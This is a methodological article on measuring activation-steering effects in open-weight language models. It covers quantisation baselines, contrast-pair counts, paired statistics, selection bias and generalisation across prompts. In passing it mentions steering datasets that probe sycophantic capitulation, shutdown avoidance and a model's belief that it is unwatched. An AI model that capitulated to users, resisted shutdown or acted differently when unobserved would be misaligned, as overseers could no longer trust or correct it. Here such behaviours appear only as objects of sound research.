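# Validity of activation interventions on open-weight language models: quantisation, prompt samples and evaluation harnesses

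## What is an activation intervention, and what can produce a false result?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. An activation intervention is a change that a researcher makes to the model's internal numbers while it runs, in order to test or alter its behaviour. If increasing one internal quantity makes the replies friendlier, and nothing else has changed, then that quantity helps produce friendliness. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that nothing else has changed, because the friendliness score also depends on which prompts the researcher chose, how precisely the computer stored the model, and how the scoring program handled the replies.

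### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

An activation intervention changes a language model's activations but not its weights. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they determine what each layer of the model computes. The activations are the model's intermediate results for a particular text. The text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through its layers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 8 billion weights and 32 layers.

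In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the computation as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. Each token position has its own residual stream, which holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, lets a "not" near the start of a sentence influence the prediction at its end. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

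The additive structure makes interventions easy. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, and a researcher can add a vector to the sum in the same way. All later layers then compute from the altered sum.

### Adding, removing and replacing

The simplest intervention adds a vector. If h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, the researcher replaces it with

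h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is the number that multiplies it. *Implementing activation steering*, a tutorial for beginners, gives a minimal recipe: record the activations for "Love" and for "Hate", subtract the second from the first, and add the result while the model processes "I hate the world".

Two words differ in many ways besides sentiment, so researchers normally average over contrast pairs, which are matched texts that differ in the target property and as little else as possible. The steering vector is then the mean activation on texts with the property minus the mean on texts without it. The pairs can still differ in a way the researcher overlooked. If the desired answer in a multiple-choice set were always option A, the vector might encode a preference for the letter A. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*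 (2024) describes shuffling the letters to avoid this.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of several thousand. On three positive film reviews the activations are (4, 5), (6, 3) and (5, 4), with mean (5, 4). On three negative reviews they are (2, 1), (1, −1) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 0). The steering vector is

v = (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4),

and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A new prompt produces h = (2, 1). At α = 0.5 the intervention gives h′ = (2, 1) + (1.5, 2) = (3.5, 3), which lies nearer the positive reviews. At α = −0.5 it gives (0.5, −1), nearer the negative ones.

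Many researchers first divide v by its length, which here gives (0.6, 0.8), and then need α = 2.5 for the same edit. A reported strength therefore means little without the length of the vector. It also means little without the size of the residual stream, which varies with depth and between models (*How Far Can You Steer?*, 2026). In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured a mean residual-stream length at a middle layer of 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 403.3 in Gemma-2-9B. Adding a vector of length 4 changes the first by 43% of its size and the second by 1%. When they used steering to change how long the models reasoned, Mistral-7B (mean residual-stream length 10.4) finished its answers normally only up to a strength of about 4 in either direction, while Gemma still did so at 200.

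A second intervention removes a direction by projection. Write u for the vector of length 1, here (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h·u measures how much of h lies along u, and the researcher subtracts that much:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For h = (2, 1) the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. Later layers can add that component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected its direction out at all 80 layers of the model.

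Patching replaces activations with those from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this layer by layer to locate the information. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so patching between them cannot show where the model processes the language or the request for a location. To trace the language, the researcher could instead pair the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it.

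In the two-number example, if the other run had produced (6, 3), a full patch would set h′ to (6, 3). A researcher can also patch along u only, which leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The other run's component along u is 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6, so h′ is (0.8, −0.6) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 4.2).

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, applied all three interventions to sentiment. Adding larger and larger negative multiples of a sentiment direction made the continuations of a glowing film review steadily more negative. On real reviews selected because the unaltered 2.8-billion-parameter model classified them correctly, removing such a direction at every token and layer cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 62%. Patching along a sentiment direction in a smaller model reversed its prediction in 53.5% of cases.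 Agreement among different interventions is better evidence than a result from any one alone, since they disturb the model in different ways.

### Why researchers need open weights, and why they quantise

Each of these interventions requires access to the activations, which commercial interfaces do not provide (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). Researchers therefore work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and they need enough memory to run them. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 gigabytes, while a high-end graphics processor such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. *NNsight and NDIF* gives a figure of one terabyte for a model with 530 billion weights.

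Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits than the released model uses. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 35 gigabytes and fits on one such processor. An 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough for a home computer. Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, steered Llama models of both sizes in 200 runs each, all at 4 bits. The smaller model ran on a consumer graphics card and the larger on rented H100s. Researchers also have a practical reason to steer quantised models, since many people deploy open-weight models in that form.

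### The causal claim

When an intervention changes the score, the researcher wants to conclude that the component of the activations along v helps produce the behaviour in this model and on prompts of this kind. This is a stronger claim than saying that v carries information about the behaviour, because a researcher may be able to read that information from the activations even if the model does not use it.

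Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and looked for a direction that separates cases in which a model switched to a wrong answer from those in which it kept the correct one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found a direction that separated the cases better than chance, but removing it changed the switching rate by −2.1 percentage points (95% interval −5.9 to +2.1), which is compatible with no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation was cleaner, and removing the direction lowered the rate from 17.8% to 13.0% (interval for the change −8.3 to −1.2 points). The separation results alone might have suggested that both directions cause switching.

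The type of intervention also limits the conclusion. Adding a direction, or patching in activations to restore a behaviour, tests whether the change is enough to produce the behaviour, while removing a direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a circuit that works only when components A and B are both active. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still off, but switching off A breaks the circuit. Someone who ran only the restoring experiment would wrongly conclude that the behaviour doesn't depend on A.

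### What else can move the score

The measured effect is an average over evaluation prompts, which the researcher keeps separate from the contrast pairs, and it can hide large differences between prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat, from 250 training samples each, and tested them on 500 others. The average effect was in the intended direction, but about a third of the individual samples moved the opposite way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. With twenty prompts, a researcher could easily draw a set that overstates or misses the effect.

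Rounding is a less obvious source of error. Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same episodes through the same model at 32 bits and in two 16-bit formats, with no intervention in any of the runs. The verdicts matched those at 32 bits in only 88.4% of episodes for one 16-bit format and 89.6% for the other. Both formats are in ordinary use, and 4-bit storage rounds the weights far more coarsely. The average may stay the same, because some verdicts go up while others go down. But if a researcher compares a steered run at one precision with an unsteered run at another, a gap of a few points may come from rounding rather than steering.

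The choice of scoring method can produce a false result. Aamir and Bin Adil also compared an emotional objection with a plain one in Qwen2.5-1.5B, scoring the same replies in two ways. When they counted only switches to a wrong answer, the plain objection did more harm. When they also counted replies in which the model gave up its answer without committing to another, the emotional objection appeared to do more harm, although this second difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a similar problem with patching, where a different metric or a different way of corrupting the prompt could change which components appeared to matter.

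Finally, adding a large enough vector to a model's activations damages the output, whatever the vector's direction. If a program detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help", a steering vector that reduces the model to gibberish will bring the refusal count to zero, and its direction will seem to control refusal. Researchers guard against this by comparing the result with the effect of a random or unrelated vector of equal size. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports interventions without this comparison and acknowledges that it cannot rule out a generic effect of intervening.

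### The baseline and the precision contrast

The effect of an intervention is the difference between the model's behaviour with the intervention and its baseline behaviour. The baseline is the behaviour of the same model at the same precision with no intervention (α = 0), so a quantised model's baseline must be measured on the quantised model itself. The reference precision is the number format in which the developer released the weights, often 16 bits. In an invented example, a steering vector is meant to make a model friendlier, and the score is the percentage of friendly replies to a fixed set of evaluation prompts.

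| | Reference precision | Quantised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered (α = 0) | 60% | 48% |
| Steered | 75% | 63% |
| Effect of the intervention | +15 points | +15 points |

The quantised model scores 12 points lower than the reference model with or without steering, and steering adds 15 points in both models. Comparing only the steered scores (63 against 75) would suggest that quantisation had weakened the steering. Comparing the steered quantised model with the unsteered reference model (63 against 60) would make steering seem barely effective. Both comparisons mix the effect of steering with the effect of quantisation.

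The precision contrast separates them. It is the intervention's effect in the quantised model minus its effect at reference precision:

(63 − 48) − (75 − 60) = 15 − 15 = 0

If the steered quantised model had scored 54%, the intervention's effect on it would have been 6 points and the contrast −9, which would be a reason to say that the intervention works less well after quantisation.

A contrast that is zero on one scale may not be zero on another. Steering raises the reference model's odds (friendly replies divided by unfriendly ones) from 1.5 to 3, a factor of 2, and the quantised model's from 0.92 to 1.70, a factor of about 1.84. Both scales are valid, so an analyst who chooses between them after seeing the results can choose which result to report.

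Baselines do move this much in practice. Bhandari and Wade's preprint reports the accuracy of four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without steering, storing Mistral-7B in a 4-bit format lowered its accuracy from 0.545 to 0.365, while the other three models lost between two and five points. Mistral's drop also distorted the contrast between precisions. Bhandari and Wade measured how much steering for sentiment reduced accuracy at each precision, using strengths that shifted sentiment by matching amounts. In Mistral, the reduction was 0.080 smaller at 4 bits than at 16 (90% interval 0.024 to 0.135). They interpret this as partly a floor effect, since a model that has already lost eighteen points has less accuracy left to lose. Reports of such a contrast should therefore include both baselines.

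An experiment run only at 4 bits, like Dadfar's two batches, fills only the right-hand column of the table. Its baseline is enough to measure an effect in the quantised model, but without the left-hand column we can't compare the effect across precisions or know its size in the model as released.

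## How many prompts does it take to measure an effect?

About 30 evaluation prompts can be enough to reliably detect a steering effect of 25 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 5 points takes roughly 900, and showing that steering works equally well before and after quantisation can take several thousand. A steering experiment also samples contrast pairs, from which the researcher computes the vector, and often several replies to each evaluation prompt. A large sample of one kind doesn't make up for a small sample of another. With 500 evaluation prompts, a researcher can precisely measure the effect of a poorly estimated vector, and a thousand replies to two prompts are weak evidence about any other prompt.

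### How many contrast pairs fix the vector?

A steering vector is an average, so it varies with the texts used to compute it. Researchers compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Braun and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B-chat, vectors computed from 5 to 30 random examples varied enough to hide any real difference between prompt formats. With 200 to 500 examples, the variation almost disappeared and the cosine similarity rose above 0.99.

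In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed a reference vector from 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviours and compared it with vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most behaviours, the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Behaviours that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs. Some of the similarity arises because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector. Comparing vectors computed from two random halves of the pairs would be a stricter check.

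The underlying rule is simple. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that when one of the two sets of texts is fixed and the other consists of N random examples, the variance of the mean difference falls in proportion to 1/N; *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) states this for concept directions, and the same arithmetic applies to the mean over n independent contrast pairs. Let s be the length of the true mean difference and T the total variance of the individual differences around it. A vector from n pairs then has an average squared length of s² + T/n, and its cosine similarity to the true direction is roughly

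1/√(1 + T/(ns²))

If 100 pairs give a similarity of 0.9, the formula gives 0.97 for 400 pairs, 0.68 for 20 and 0.42 for 5. The vector from 5 pairs is about twice as long as the one from 100, and most of the extra length is noise. At the same steering strength, the 5-pair vector disturbs the model more and steers it less.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, in tests with a "vegan" persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low steering strengths, while vectors from many examples kept improving as the strength rose. Comparing sample sizes at one fixed strength therefore confounds the vector's quality with its length.

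Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, varied the number of examples used to compute steering vectors for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and measured how often the steered models gave the intended answer. The benefit of further examples tailed off at about 80 to 100, and vectors from 160 to 800 examples performed almost identically. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, vectors from a single pair cut the smaller model's score by 31% and the larger model's by 60%, relative to no steering. With five pairs, the smaller model lost nothing and the larger one lost 9%. Some of the loss in MMLU score probably came from the greater length of the small-sample vectors, because Hao and colleagues added the mean difference without rescaling it.

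For multiple-choice behaviours in Llama models, 100 to 150 pairs is a reasonable starting point. Behaviours will need more if their pairs point in scattered directions. A stable vector can still depend on the format of the prompts that produced it, and adding pairs in the same format won't reveal that.

### Paired and unpaired comparisons

In an invented example, steering raises the number of friendly replies from 12 of 20 prompts to 17 of 20, or by 25 points. Another 20 prompts would give a different figure, and the standard error estimates how large such differences typically are. If the steered and unsteered replies came from separate sets of n prompts, the standard error would be

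SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/20 + 0.85 × 0.15/20) ≈ 0.136

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about −2 to +52 points. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the results from 20 prompts are consistent with steering having no effect. With 200 prompts at the same rates, the interval runs from about +17 to +33. Ten times as many prompts make it only about three times narrower, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts.

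Normally, though, the researcher runs the same prompts with and without steering. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the change on each prompt. If b prompts flip from unfriendly to friendly and c flip the other way, then

effect = (b − c)/n

SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / (n(n − 1))]

The totals of 12 and 17 don't determine b and c. For example, five prompts may have flipped to friendly and none back, or eight to friendly and three back.

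| Flips to friendly, of 20 | Flips to unfriendly, of 20 | Effect | 95% interval | 95% interval with 200 prompts and the same shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | +25 points | +6 to +44 | +19 to +31 |
| 8 | 3 | +25 points | −6 to +56 | +15 to +35 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons wherever possible, because questions that are easy in one condition tend to be easy in the other, and pairing removes this shared variation. In the lower row of the table, however, pairing widens the interval, because the prompts that began friendly were less likely to end friendly than those that began unfriendly. The counts also show that steering went the wrong way on three prompts, which can't be seen from the totals.

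Some answers flip without any intervention because models usually generate text partly at random. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this variation by running each model twice under identical settings. On 30 questions about self-interest, each in six paraphrases, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. A steering study can measure its own variation by running the unsteered model twice.

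### When the sample is small

The 1.96 in these intervals comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Twenty scores may be too few for this to hold. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known accuracies and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

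The usual formula gives an interval from 69% to 101% for 17 friendly replies out of 20. For 20 out of 20, its interval has zero width, which would imply that the model is certain to be friendly every time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval for single percentages. The Wilson interval, an older formula that works better near 0% and 100%, runs from 64% to 95% for 17 out of 20 and from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. They recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons.

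Even the result in the more favourable row of the table, where all five flips went the same way, is not significant at the usual 5% level. If steering had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. However, the approximate interval of +6 to +44 excludes zero.

Miller recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that these work with thousands. Steering studies often have only a few dozen prompts, so Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small samples applies to them.

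### Planning the number of evaluation prompts

A researcher can estimate the required number before running the experiment. Let δ be the smallest effect worth detecting and f the share of prompts that flip in either direction. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of prompts is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²)/δ²

If 30% of prompts flip, this gives the following numbers.

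| Effect to detect | Evaluation prompts |
| --- | --- |
| 25 points | 30 |
| 10 points | 230 |
| 5 points | 930 |
| 3 points | 2,600 |

Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, because it scores each question by the probability of the correct answer, which varies less than a right-or-wrong score. The number of prompts needed depends just as much on the share whose result flips, which the researcher can estimate from a pilot run. If 10% flip, about 310 prompts are enough to detect a 5-point effect.

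### Why a hundred replies to one prompt are not a hundred prompts

Generating more replies is easier than writing more prompts, and it does reduce the randomness within each prompt. It doesn't reduce the differences between prompts. When a sample contains m replies per prompt, its variance is larger than that of the same number of independent replies by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

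1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With 100 replies to each of two prompts and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 200 replies carry about as much information as 200/10.9 ≈ 18 independent ones. Generating more replies to the same prompts hardly helps, because each prompt can provide at most as much information as 1/ρ = 10 independent replies, for a total of 20.

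In an intervention experiment, the relevant ρ is that of the change in score on each prompt. Pairing removes differences in the prompts' baseline scores but not differences in how steering affects each prompt, which can be large. In tests by Braun and colleagues, about a third of samples moved in the wrong direction. The score came directly from the model's preference between two answers, so random generation can't explain the spread.

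A few replies per prompt can still be worthwhile. In Miller's example, answers are scored right or wrong, and the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly over the questions from 0 to 1. Two replies per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four by a half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds. If the answer is a single token, recording the token's probability achieves the full two-thirds reduction without repeated sampling. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's word choice is) merely to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, a question that the model would get right 51% of the time is always marked right, and one at 49% is always marked wrong. In the same example, this triples the variance between questions.

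The same problem arises when evaluation prompts are paraphrases of one another or come from a template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. Confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates the nominal 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The plain design effect predicted a somewhat smaller increase than Qiu measured, because it ignores that the templates came from a limited pool. Correcting for this made the prediction almost exact.

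The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which treats related prompts as a group. On two reading-comprehension tests and a multilingual mathematics test, Miller found that clustered standard errors were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as ordinary ones. But the method estimates how much groups vary from those in the sample, so it needs a fair number of them. Qiu tried a related method, which resamples whole groups, on programming tasks from public code repositories. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time with tasks from eight repositories, 53% of the time with two, and never with one. An experiment with two prompts also has too few groups, and no later calculation can correct for that without outside information about how much prompts differ. Qiu got good results by estimating ρ from earlier data.

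The number of prompts needed depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. The trade publication Executive Gov summarises them as benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on a broader population of similar questions. Two hundred replies are plenty for a claim about two particular prompts, but the number of prompts limits how precisely an evaluator can measure a direction's effect on the model's behaviour in general.

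Researchers can use existing libraries for these calculations. Bowyer and colleagues provide a small one for Bayesian intervals, and *evalci* (2026) describes one for paired and clustered comparisons.

### Choosing the layer and strength

Researchers often choose a layer and steering strength by trying many combinations and keeping the one that scores best. Its score on the same prompts usually overstates the effect, because it is partly due to luck.

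Reporting only the best layer can greatly inflate the measured effect. Suppose that steering does nothing at any of a model's 32 layers, and that with 20 prompts each measured change has a standard error of 10 points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would show an average rise of about 21 points. With 200 prompts, the rise would still be 6 or 7 points. In practice, neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces the inflation, but trying several strengths at each layer increases it.

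Kaplan's study, which concerns further training rather than steering, contains a likely example of an estimate shrinking after a behaviour was chosen for its large effect. In a preliminary run, training a model on harmful medical advice lowered its self-interest score by about 18 points (interval about 7 to 30). Kaplan chose this behaviour and one other out of seven because they had shifted most clearly, then wrote new questions for both. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points (interval 8 to 17). The two estimates are compatible, but Kaplan notes that some shrinkage is to be expected after this kind of selection.

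Held-out prompts remove this bias. The researcher chooses the layer and strength using one set of prompts, then measures the effect once on another. Together with the contrast pairs, this makes three sets with no overlap. If the researcher gets a disappointing result and goes back to try another layer, the held-out set has become part of the selection, and the experiment needs a new held-out set.

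Paraphrases and variants of one question have to stay in the same set. Qiu first split the mathematics templates at random within each difficulty level, so no template appeared in both sets. But the easy and hard versions came from the same original questions, so most of the original questions in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one. Qiu then repeated the analysis, splitting by original question.

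Hao and colleagues tried out layers and strengths on their test questions. This is adequate for mapping how performance varies with the setting, but the peak of such a curve is a biased estimate of the best setting's effect. Braun and colleagues avoided a search by taking layer 13 from earlier work, but that work had used the same model and the same 36 collections of questions, so the choice was not completely independent of the data.

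Selection can also distort a comparison between precisions. If a researcher picks the layer and strength that work best at reference precision, and reports scores on the same prompts, chance inflates the reference model's measured effect more than the quantised model's. Steering will then tend to look weaker in the quantised model even if quantisation has no influence on it.

### Showing that two effects are the same

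A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two conditions are the same, because a small experiment will miss most differences. In the smaller Qwen model that Aamir and Bin Adil tested, removing the direction had no significant effect, but the interval extended down to −5.9 points, so it included the −4.8-point change that they found in the larger model and called causal.

Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. For example, they might decide that a precision contrast within 3 points either way is too small to matter. They can then conclude equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test consists of two checks, one against each limit, each with the usual 5% risk of error.

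A precision contrast involves four conditions, since both models run with and without steering. Suppose for simplicity that all four score near 85% and that each has its own n prompts. The contrast's standard error is then

SE = √(4 × 0.85 × 0.15/n)

With 200 prompts per condition, the standard error of the contrast is about 5.05 points, so the 90% interval extends 1.645 × 5.05 = 8.3 points either side of the estimate. Even if the observed contrast were exactly zero, the interval would extend far beyond the equivalence margin, so no result from such an experiment could establish equivalence.

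At roughly 1,500 prompts per condition, the interval extends 3 points either side of the observed contrast, so it fits within the margin only if that contrast is almost exactly zero. This will rarely happen, even when the true contrast is zero. If the true contrast is zero, the experiment needs about 4,900 prompts per condition for an 80% chance that the interval fits.

Running all four conditions on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. If scores correlate at 0.5 between each pair of conditions, half as many prompts are enough, or about 2,400. Widening the margin to 5 points reduces this to fewer than 900, but the researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference without formally fixing it beforehand, reported the largest change the 90% interval allowed, and left readers to judge whether that was small enough.

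The margin also has to suit the size of the effect. If steering adds 15 points at reference precision, a contrast of −3 means quantisation removes a fifth of the effect. If steering adds only 4 points, a quantised model could lose most of the effect and still pass the test.

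## Does the effect hold when the prompts change?

Steering effects often carry over to new prompts on average, but they tend to shrink, and on some prompts they reverse. A test can miss this if its prompts are too alike. For example, a thousand questions that all quote a statement and ask whether the model would say it, Yes or No, will give a precise estimate of the effect on questions of that form. They give no information about the effect on open questions or long conversations, and clustered standard errors can't correct for kinds of prompt that are missing from the sample.

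Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study this problem, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, which is also the source of the shuffled answer letters described earlier. They point out that previous work had mostly reported average effects, measured on prompts similar to those used to build the vector.

### The effect on each prompt

Tan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat on 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them from a collection that a language model had written to probe other models' behaviour. The questions covered political and religious opinions, personality traits, and preferences for immediate rewards and for avoiding shutdown. They used 40% of each set to compute the steering vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to measure the effect.

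Their measure uses logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For each question, they subtracted the logit of the undesired option from that of the desired one at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope steerability. If the differences are −0.5, 0.4 and 1.3 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 0.9, and each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the desired option over the undesired one by about 2.5. If the differences are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, the slope is −0.3, and steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

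Every behaviour had some prompts with negative slopes. In several of the 40 sets, steering moved almost half the prompts the wrong way. Behaviours that were hard to steer often had two separate clusters of prompts, and sometimes one of the clusters had negative slopes.

The answer format caused part of this variation. Tan and colleagues found that steering worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter or word, even though they had shuffled the answers in the contrast pairs. Yes was generally easier to steer towards than No, but the favoured letter differed between behaviours. Shuffling the answers in the evaluation prompts too gives a fair average over the formats, but doesn't remove the difference between them. For many behaviours, these biases left most of the variation unexplained.

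The share of reversed prompts is an imperfect measure because it counts a tiny reversal the same as a large one. If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.7, the probability of the desired option falls from 95% to 94% (counting only the two options), and the model will almost always give the same answer.

Steering can also fail without reversing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, a 2026 preprint, examines prompts on which the target word did not become the model's most likely next token. In the most common type of failure, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the prompt's activations pointed away from the steering direction. These percentages aren't rates of reversal, because they describe where the activations lay, not which way steering moved the answer. In another 10% to 35% of failures, the activations looked like those of successful prompts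 and the target word ranked second to fifth. A score based only on the top answer counts these near misses as complete failures.

### How a positive average can hide reversals

Take 200 evaluation prompts and a vector meant to make a model friendlier. On 140 of them, which ask for advice, steering raises the chance of a friendly reply by 20 points. On the other 60, which are complaints, it lowers the chance by 15 points. The average effect is

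0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 15 = +9.5 points

with a 95% confidence interval of about +7 to +12. The interval is narrow and well above zero, yet no prompt moved by 9.5 points and 30% of them moved the wrong way. The average also depends on the mixture of prompts.

| Share of complaints | Average effect |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | +20 points |
| 30% | +9.5 points |
| 57% | about 0 |
| 70% | −4.5 points |
| 100% | −15 points |

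Two researchers could have reached different conclusions, each correct for their own prompts. One who had written only requests for advice would have reported a 20-point effect with hardly any uncertainty, while one who had collected mostly complaints would have concluded that the vector makes the model less friendly.

Reporting the share of reversed prompts next to the average would reveal the problem, but that share is hard to measure in free text because some prompts will seem to reverse by chance. Suppose steering has no effect and the model gives a friendly reply 60% of the time. If a researcher generates ten steered and ten unsteered replies to each prompt, about 41% of prompts will show fewer friendly replies under steering. One remedy is to split each prompt's steered and unsteered replies into two halves, pick out the prompts that seem to reverse in one half, and measure them again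 in the other. If the reversals were due to chance, the average effect on those prompts in the second half will be close to the average for all prompts.

Tan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by reading the logits directly.

### New system and user prompts

In a further experiment, Tan and colleagues changed the text around the questions. They computed vectors under a neutral system prompt (the instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message) and applied them to questions with an extra sentence in the user's message. For the behaviour "believes it is not being watched by humans", they added a sentence telling the model either that it was being watched or that it wasn't. They also computed vectors under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied them when the user's message discouraged it, and vice versa.

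Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting were mostly easy to steer in the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, steerability was lower in the new settings, particularly for Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't reflect this drop because it only measures whether the behaviours keep their order, and would be 1 even if every effect had halved.

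An effect may be weaker in a new setting because the vector fits that setting badly, or because the behaviour is hard to steer there with any vector. To separate these explanations, Tan and colleagues rescaled the vectors to equal length and divided the slope of the transferred vector by the slope of a native vector, computed in the new setting. If the transferred vector has a slope of 0.9 and the native one 1.2, the ratio is 0.75, so the transferred vector does three quarters as well. When they related this ratio to the model's unsteered behaviour, they left out cases where the slope was below 0.25, since dividing by a number near zero gives mostly noise.

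Steering transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, although the relationship was weak in Llama and moderate in Qwen. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

Largely the same behaviours were also hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 in the original setting. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the set of questions. If so, testing a second model on the same questions is a poor substitute for trying different questions.

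### Different ways of writing the contrast pairs

Braun examined whether better contrast pairs would make steering more reliable. In the thesis, Braun varied three features of the texts used to compute the vectors: whether they end with the answer filled in, whether they begin with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether they include five worked examples. These features give seven types of prompt, because a text with none of them would be identical in both halves of a pair. For each type, Braun computed vectors for the same 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-chat.

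The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Their average effects were still similar, and no type was consistently best. Depending on the type, 29% to 43% of evaluation samples moved the wrong way.

Across behaviours, the average effects of many pairs of prompt types correlated above 0.8, but across individual samples the correlations varied widely and some were negative. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect but reverse the model's behaviour on different prompts. The same could happen with one vector at two precisions, so an average difference near zero between the precisions would not show that quantisation left the effect on each prompt unchanged.

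Adding an instruction and leaving the answer blank made the vectors very stable. For most behaviours, a vector computed from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from all the data. But this stability didn't make steering more reliable. The pairs produced similar vectors because they all contained much the same instruction, and a vector can capture that instruction's effect very precisely but still fail to steer the model on some questions.

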